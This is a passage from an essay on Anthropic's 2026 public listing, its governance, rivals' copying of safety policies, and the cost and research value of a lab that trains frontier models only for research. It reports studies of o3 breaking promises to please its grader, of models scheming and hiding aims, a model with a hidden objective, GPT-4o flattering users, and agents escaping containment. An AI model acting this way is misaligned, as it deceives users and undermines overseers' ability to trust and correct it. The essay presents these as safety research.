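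The trust also has less expertise in AI safety than it once did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 for a government post. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Nothing suggests that commercial pressure drove this change.

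Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms in court. Sharma reports that they need 10% of the relevant voting shares, held for at least a year. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, perhaps a third of them without votes, so 10% of the rest is about 1.2 billion. The company sold about 1 billion in the listing, so even all the buyers together would probably fall short.

The founders' share exists because Anthropic sold stock to the public. It protects managers from shareholders who want quicker profits, but not from their own financial interests. Each founder held about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $20 billion at the listing price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%. Employees own shares too, so trustees who forced out a chief executive to stop a release could face a revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board.

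Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### Which safety measures rivals copied

Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals would copy its safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes how this can work through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This effect is plausible where a few hundred researchers are in great demand, but the only evidence for it is his own account. It also doesn't obviously require customers, though it does require a company that researchers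 want to join.

The public record shows the order in which companies acted.

| Measure | Anthropic | Rivals | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy on catastrophic risks | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; 11 companies by early 2026 | Requests from 2023; EU duties from August 2025; California law from January 2026 |
| Exception if rivals lack safeguards | Widened October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | None |
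| Stronger protection against biological misuse | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | No specific duty |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | White House accord urges similar steps |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first two rivals to adopt safety policies, and no law requiring them was in force. Imitation of Anthropic is a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic claims some credit, but governments were also asking for such policies. Britain requested them from leading developers before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team days before the meeting. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. A nonprofit evaluator now called METR had also helped develop the idea of these policies and was recommending them to the industry.

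The Seoul promise and then the law probably influenced later adopters more than Anthropic's example did. The two explanations overlap, since Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws. If so, Anthropic may have had its largest influence through legislators, who needed a working example to copy. Anthropic could have supplied one whether or not it had paying customers.

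It is unclear whether OpenAI followed Anthropic in adopting biological safeguards or whether both companies' models reached dangerous abilities at about the same time and the companies applied policies they already had. Their use of evaluators is a better example of possible imitation because they acted only a month apart, but the White House was also encouraging the practice.

Companies also copied, or independently reached, weaker terms. Anthropic widened the exception it could use if rivals were careless, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause, again citing competitors. Rivals seem to have adopted the relatively undemanding measures, but even Anthropic did not keep the one that could have made a company lose its place at the frontier. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken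 their own policies.

### The break with safety researchers

Many people in AI safety had tolerated Anthropic's commercial strategy because they trusted the company more than its rivals. By autumn 2026 some of them had lost that trust. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

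On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters.

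The signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, who belong to the field that Anthropic came from, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI development to go faster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Nobody has surveyed the field, so the size of the split is unclear.

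The charge that developers quietly weakened their pledges is accurate, although only some of the changes were quiet. Anthropic announced the 2026 revision and explained it at length, but the wider exception of 2024 and the narrower security standard of 2025 were in footnotes.

The critics object mainly to Anthropic's research, and less to its customers. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing self-improving AI as the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, the company has given investors a commercial reason for the work its former allies fear most.

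Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. Amodei gives a fuller answer in his essay, where he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he now wants the industry to slow down, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on self-improvement.

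According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had stopped promising pauses of this kind in February, so this one was voluntary. It is the best evidence so far that commercial pressure does not determine every decision at the company.

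Anthropic can afford a pause. Sharma suggests boards should test whether their company could survive a 90-day delay. At third-quarter rates, 90 days of compute and other cash costs come to about $14 billion, less than 7% of what Anthropic held after the listing, and it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Losing customers to rivals that keep releasing new models would hurt it more. A pause in general release also doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from training stronger models and using them for its own research, which the protesters had asked it to stop.

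## The alternative: training frontier models only for research

When Anthropic paused new releases in November 2026, it could still train stronger models and use them in-house. A research-only developer would work that way permanently and publish what it learned. Anthropic came closest to this in its first two years, when it had no product, but training cost far less then.

### What a developer gains by selling nothing

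A developer that trains frontier models only for research saves the most by not running inference for customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. It also needs no sales staff or marketing, so nearly all its money can go to research.

A research-only developer would also be free of the release schedule that customers impose. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months, many customers would presumably keep using the old one, but rivals' new releases would tempt them to leave. A research-only developer could spend those six months looking for problems in its model and lose little by the delay.

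Selling access also helps competitors through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Outsiders couldn't distil a research-only developer's models because they couldn't query them, but they could still learn from its papers and former employees.

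A model can do harm even if customers never use it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes a summer of revelations that leading companies' agents had broken containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. A research-only developer that ran agents in its experiments would need containment as good as a commercial developer's, and protection against theft.

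### What it gives up

The main loss from training frontier models only for research is revenue, which provides money directly and persuades investors to supply more. The laboratory would have to raise its whole budget every year from people who expect no profit, and that budget would grow as frontier models became more expensive to train.

A research-only laboratory would also struggle to hire. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic own shares that have made some of them very rich, while a laboratory with no prospect of profit can offer only a salary and the work. Some people would accept that, as several founding members of OpenAI did in 2015, but the financial sacrifice is much larger now.

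A developer without users would learn less about how people use its models. It would also have less influence over other companies, because it could not take their customers. The loss of influence seems the weakest of these objections, because Anthropic worked with policymakers before it had a product.

### A budget with full research compute

The first version of the budget covers a research programme like a leading company's. It equals Anthropic's compute bill minus the cost of serving customers, plus the cost of staff.

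1. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $25 billion a year.
2. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. Anthropic's share has probably fallen since then because its sales grew so quickly. The central estimate is half, with a third as the low case and 60% as the high one.
3. The laboratory's own staff have to run its models. The estimate adds 5% of research compute for this, which is a guess and may count some spending twice.
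4. The central estimate assumes 1,500 people at $1 million each, including offices and other overheads. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, but many of them sell or support products.

| Billions of dollars a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 8.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Inference for the laboratory's own staff | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff and overheads | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
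| Total (rounded) | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The low case has 1,000 staff. The high case has 1,500 at $3 million each, a figure that may be closer to what the laboratory would have to pay to compete for researchers. If staff made up 29% of development cost, the lowest share that Epoch AI found for earlier models, the central case would need more than $5 billion for staff. The central estimate therefore assumes that many people would accept far less pay than a company would offer.

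The cost of a final training run provides a check on the compute figure. If a frontier run in mid-2026 cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion and made up the same 9.6% of research compute as OpenAI's final runs in 2024, the whole programme would need $12.5 billion to $18 billion. That is close to the estimate from Anthropic's accounts, although both methods use rough inputs and OpenAI's ratio covers several models released in one year.

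### A budget with one final training run

A cheaper laboratory would train one frontier model a year and run few experiments. It would copy methods that others had already tested.

1. The final training run costs $1.5 billion in the central case. The low case uses $0.5 billion, roughly the cost of Grok 4 and still near the top of the public estimates. The high case uses $1.7 billion.
2. Experiments add 20%, 50% or 100% of the cost of the run. At OpenAI in 2024 they and other research added more than 900%.
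3. Running the finished model for study adds another 10%.
4. The laboratory employs 200, 300 or 500 people at $1 million each.

| Billions of dollars a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Experiments | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Inference for study | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Staff and overheads | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total (rounded) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

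The central total of $2.7 billion probably allows too little for experiments. Frontier companies no longer publish most of what they learn from their experiments, so an outsider would have to guess at many choices, and a failed training run would add $1.5 billion. Some developers that catch up cheaply may do so partly by distilling a commercial model, which a safety laboratory could hardly do without permission.

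A developer could also train useful models some distance behind the frontier for much less money, as MiniMax and Z.ai do. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, according to Denain and Wu. Multiplying each total by the share spent on final training runs gives about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai. A donor satisfied with models at that level could pay for the computing with a large but ordinary grant.

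### Who could afford it

The table compares the central budgets with some existing sources of money. The figures for public bodies are approximate recent budgets.

| Source | Billions of dollars a year | Share of the $15 billion programme | Share of the $2.7 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | 1.5 | 10% | 56% |
| Donations to AI safety expected in 2026 | 1.8 | 12% | 67% |
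| US National Science Foundation, all fields | 9 | 60% | 3 times |
| A 5% payout from fortunes made in AI | 21 | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| NASA | 25 | 1.7 times | 9 times |

Existing donors could not fund either version without stopping most of their other work. A group of rich governments could fund the single-run laboratory on the scale of CERN, which more than 20 countries fund jointly. The full programme would cost more than the National Science Foundation's entire budget, so it would need either a national commitment like the American space programme or a large part of the wealth now held in AI companies' shares.

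The cost also rises every year. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold annually. If spending on research compute grew as quickly, the full programme would need $50 billion for it in 2027. Growth of 2.4 to 3.5 times would raise the single-run laboratory's total from $2.7 billion to between $6 billion and $9 billion. Public budgets rarely grow that fast. CERN's members could plan the Large Hadron Collider over decades because its goal stayed the same.

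A laboratory could choose to train a new model only every few years, but judging by Epoch AI's findings, open models, which anyone can download, would probably catch up with each one within about a year. A laboratory that trained a single model would therefore pay $2.7 billion for it when it could soon download an equally capable one for free. Its own model would have other advantages, including a full record of how it was trained, but whether those are worth the money depends on what safety researchers need.

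### What five pieces of research needed

The following examples test Anthropic's claims that important safety research needs frontier models and that researchers must train those models themselves. The examples cover several kinds of model access but are not a representative sample of the field.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers can understand most individual neurons in a network. A neuron is a small unit that outputs a positive or negative number. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that about 90% of these poles had one main function.

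Cammarata's team needed to see the model's neurons, which an outsider who rents access to Claude or ChatGPT can't do. With Qwen3-32B, they could do so without training the model or paying its developer. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. For another part of the work, Cammarata trained versions of an early image-recognition network across a 300-fold range in size, which required far less than a frontier budget.

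Research into how training changes a model needs more access. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them.

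Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

OpenAI's o3 model became much more responsive to the grader as training continued. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version.

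Nobody outside OpenAI could have found this alone, because the study used unreleased versions of o3 saved before any safety training. But several of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, an independent organisation, so they didn't have to train a model themselves to get access. They also didn't need the newest model, since OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, fifteen months before the study appeared.

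The researchers could test their method on open models. The average shift towards the grader in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat for reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, reports that a second open model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which was consistent with other evidence that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

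Some questions do require models near the frontier. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo examined whether models would hide their real aims while pretending to follow instructions, and found behaviour consistent with this in controlled tests of several frontier models. A weak model may be unable to plan such deception, so its good behaviour would be little evidence that stronger models behave well.

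The researchers ran the tests mainly by giving the models tasks and reading what they did. An outsider can do much of this by paying for API access. To try a method of reducing the behaviour, the researchers also had to train models further, which required a developer's help. Outsiders have API access partly because companies sell it. If every safety-motivated developer had kept its models private, independent researchers might have had less to test.

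Anthropic's auditing game shows the value of different kinds of access more directly. In early 2025 the company trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the team limited to a programming interface did not. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public replication of the model and datasets so that outsiders could test their own auditing methods without needing Anthropic's model.

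The fifth example came from ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first had seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

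OpenAI could have caught ChatGPT's flattery with a better test, but it could hardly have learned in a laboratory how many people had begun asking the chatbot for deeply personal advice. This use, which OpenAI said had been much less common a year earlier, made the flattery more dangerous.

### Frontier access, own training and sales

The table separates what each piece of research needed.

| Research | A current frontier model? | Training a model from the start? | Selling access? |
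|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, on neurons | No | Only small image models | No |
| Højmark and colleagues, on reward-seeking | No, but saved versions of a recent one | No, but a developer had to share them | No |
| OpenAI and Apollo, on scheming | Yes | No, but the remedy needed further training | No, though sales can give outsiders access |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, on hidden objectives | No | No | No |
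| GPT-4o and personal advice | No, but a widely used one | No | No, but it needed a public release |

None of the five required the researchers' own organisation to sell a model. Even the evidence from ordinary use came largely from people who paid nothing. Serving ChatGPT's free users cost OpenAI around $4 billion in 2025, or between $5 and $10 per weekly user. A research-only developer could therefore serve a million people free for perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year. It would learn less from them than OpenAI learns from hundreds of millions, and it would lose some of the advantages of secrecy.

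The need for frontier models is stronger but depends on the question. Researchers can develop many methods on open models and then check whether the results hold on larger ones. This check matters because a method that works on a small model may become much more laborious on a big one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest.

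Training a frontier model oneself is the hardest requirement to justify with these examples. OpenAI supplied the saved versions and training records that were important to Højmark and colleagues. The best argument for independent training is that a company can refuse to share its models, delay a result or withdraw access. A laboratory with its own model could look for embarrassing problems without asking permission. It could also try changes to the whole training process, which no outside researcher can do with a finished model.

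That independence is probably not worth $2.7 billion a year while some companies cooperate. The case for spending the money would be stronger if they stopped cooperating, or if researchers found a promising way to train safer models and no company would test it at full scale.

### Developers that already work without selling models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, is the best-known noncommercial developer of language models. In August 2025 it won $152 million over five years for open scientific models, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. That averages about $30 million a year, on top of the support Ai2 gets from Allen's philanthropic estate.

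Ai2's Olmo models are far smaller than frontier models. Ai2 says training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $2.75 million, roughly 1/180 of the cost of training Grok 4. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, the research compute for such a model would cost $12 million to $29 million, which a grant could cover.

Comparing training costs makes Ai2 look further behind in ability than it is, since a later version of the same model scored close to Grok 4 on several tests. Standard tests may still miss differences in performance on long or unfamiliar tasks. For many researchers, Olmo's openness matters more than its rank. Ai2 publishes its training data, code and saved versions from different stages of training, so anyone can study how an ability developed. inneratom-ai included Olmo models in the neuron study.

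Switzerland has taken a similar route with public money. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 4,096 chips in a state-funded supercomputer. Training Grok 4 would have occupied about 25 times as many chips for 102 days.

Unlike those two projects, LawZero, a nonprofit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, exists mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It began with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Bengio expected the money to fund about 18 months of basic research. The $30 million is 1% of the central budget for a laboratory with one frontier training run a year.

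LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could, for example, estimate whether an action proposed by another AI is likely to cause harm, so that people or software can block it. Bengio planned to start from open models and show that the method works on a small scale.

But he also said that a system guarding an AI agent must be at least as capable as the agent. He hoped the early results would persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a version at frontier scale. LawZero therefore plans to delay the large compute bill until there is evidence that the method is worth the money. This seems a better use of scarce donations than buying a frontier run first, though it leaves LawZero dependent on someone else to fund the frontier-scale version.

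Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion from investors by April 2025 without a product.

### Could microscope AI compete?

These laboratories mostly produce models or research for others to use. A research-only developer could instead train models for Microscope AI, in which people study a trained model and apply what they learn themselves. Cammarata coined the name, and Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* in 2019. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) examined whether Microscope AI could compete with AI that acts on its own. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later joined Anthropic.

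Hubinger divided competitiveness into two parts. A proposal is "training competitive" if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. It is "performance competitive" if the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Hubinger thought that training powerful predictors would probably be competitive, given the success of models such as GPT-2. It was uncertain whether researchers could extract the models' knowledge, because that depended on how good the tools for examining networks became.

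Those tools have improved a lot. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in an open model. Using a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This suggests that software could do much of the examination that would otherwise take an enormous number of people.

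Describing parts of a network is still far from learning something new from it. Cammarata's examples include neurons for the Titanic and "do it yourself", concepts people already understand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

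One small success came from Google DeepMind, where researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. All four then solved more of the related puzzles. Chess has clear rules and a reliable way to tell good moves from bad ones, so extracting new ideas about biology or economics from a language model would probably be much harder.

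Hubinger was more doubtful about performance. Microscope AI gives people better knowledge and leaves them to act on it. That might work where a few big decisions matter most, such as in running a company or directing AI research, because involving a person in each decision adds little burden. It would not work for fine physical control, or for huge numbers of small decisions that are not worth a person's time.

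In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a broader argument against AI systems that only give advice. Their users have an economic reason to let them act, because keeping a person in the loop is slower and more expensive. An AI that can act can also learn faster by choosing its own experiments.

The market since then has mostly supported Gwern's view. Customers pay Anthropic for large amounts of work by its programming agents, and a report on what Claude knows about programming would be of little use to them. Companies now want agents to do even AI research, which Hubinger gave as an example of work that might suit microscope AI.

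Microscope AI might still be useful without winning that market. Hubinger wrote that a safe proposal should also reduce risk, for example by showing how to build safe AI or helping with later safety research. People might use what they learned from a predictor to build agents more safely. A laboratory could also keep the model private and earn some income by selling a drug or material it discovered with the model. No laboratory has yet shown that it could earn enough this way to pay for frontier training.

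The approach also has a technical problem. It assumes a model that predicts without pursuing goals, and Hubinger was unsure that anyone could draw a clear line between the two. To answer the question "what is the best action for this person?", a model may have to search for good actions. The developer would need to detect such a search and stop the training before the model became able to hide what it was doing.

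Frontier developers now train their models heavily by rewarding successful actions, which makes them less like pure predictors. The o3 study found its problem in that part of training. A laboratory that trained only predictors would have a safer model to examine, but it would miss some of the dangers in the models that companies deploy. To study those dangers, it would have to train agents too, and would then need the safeguards that microscope AI was meant to make unnecessary.
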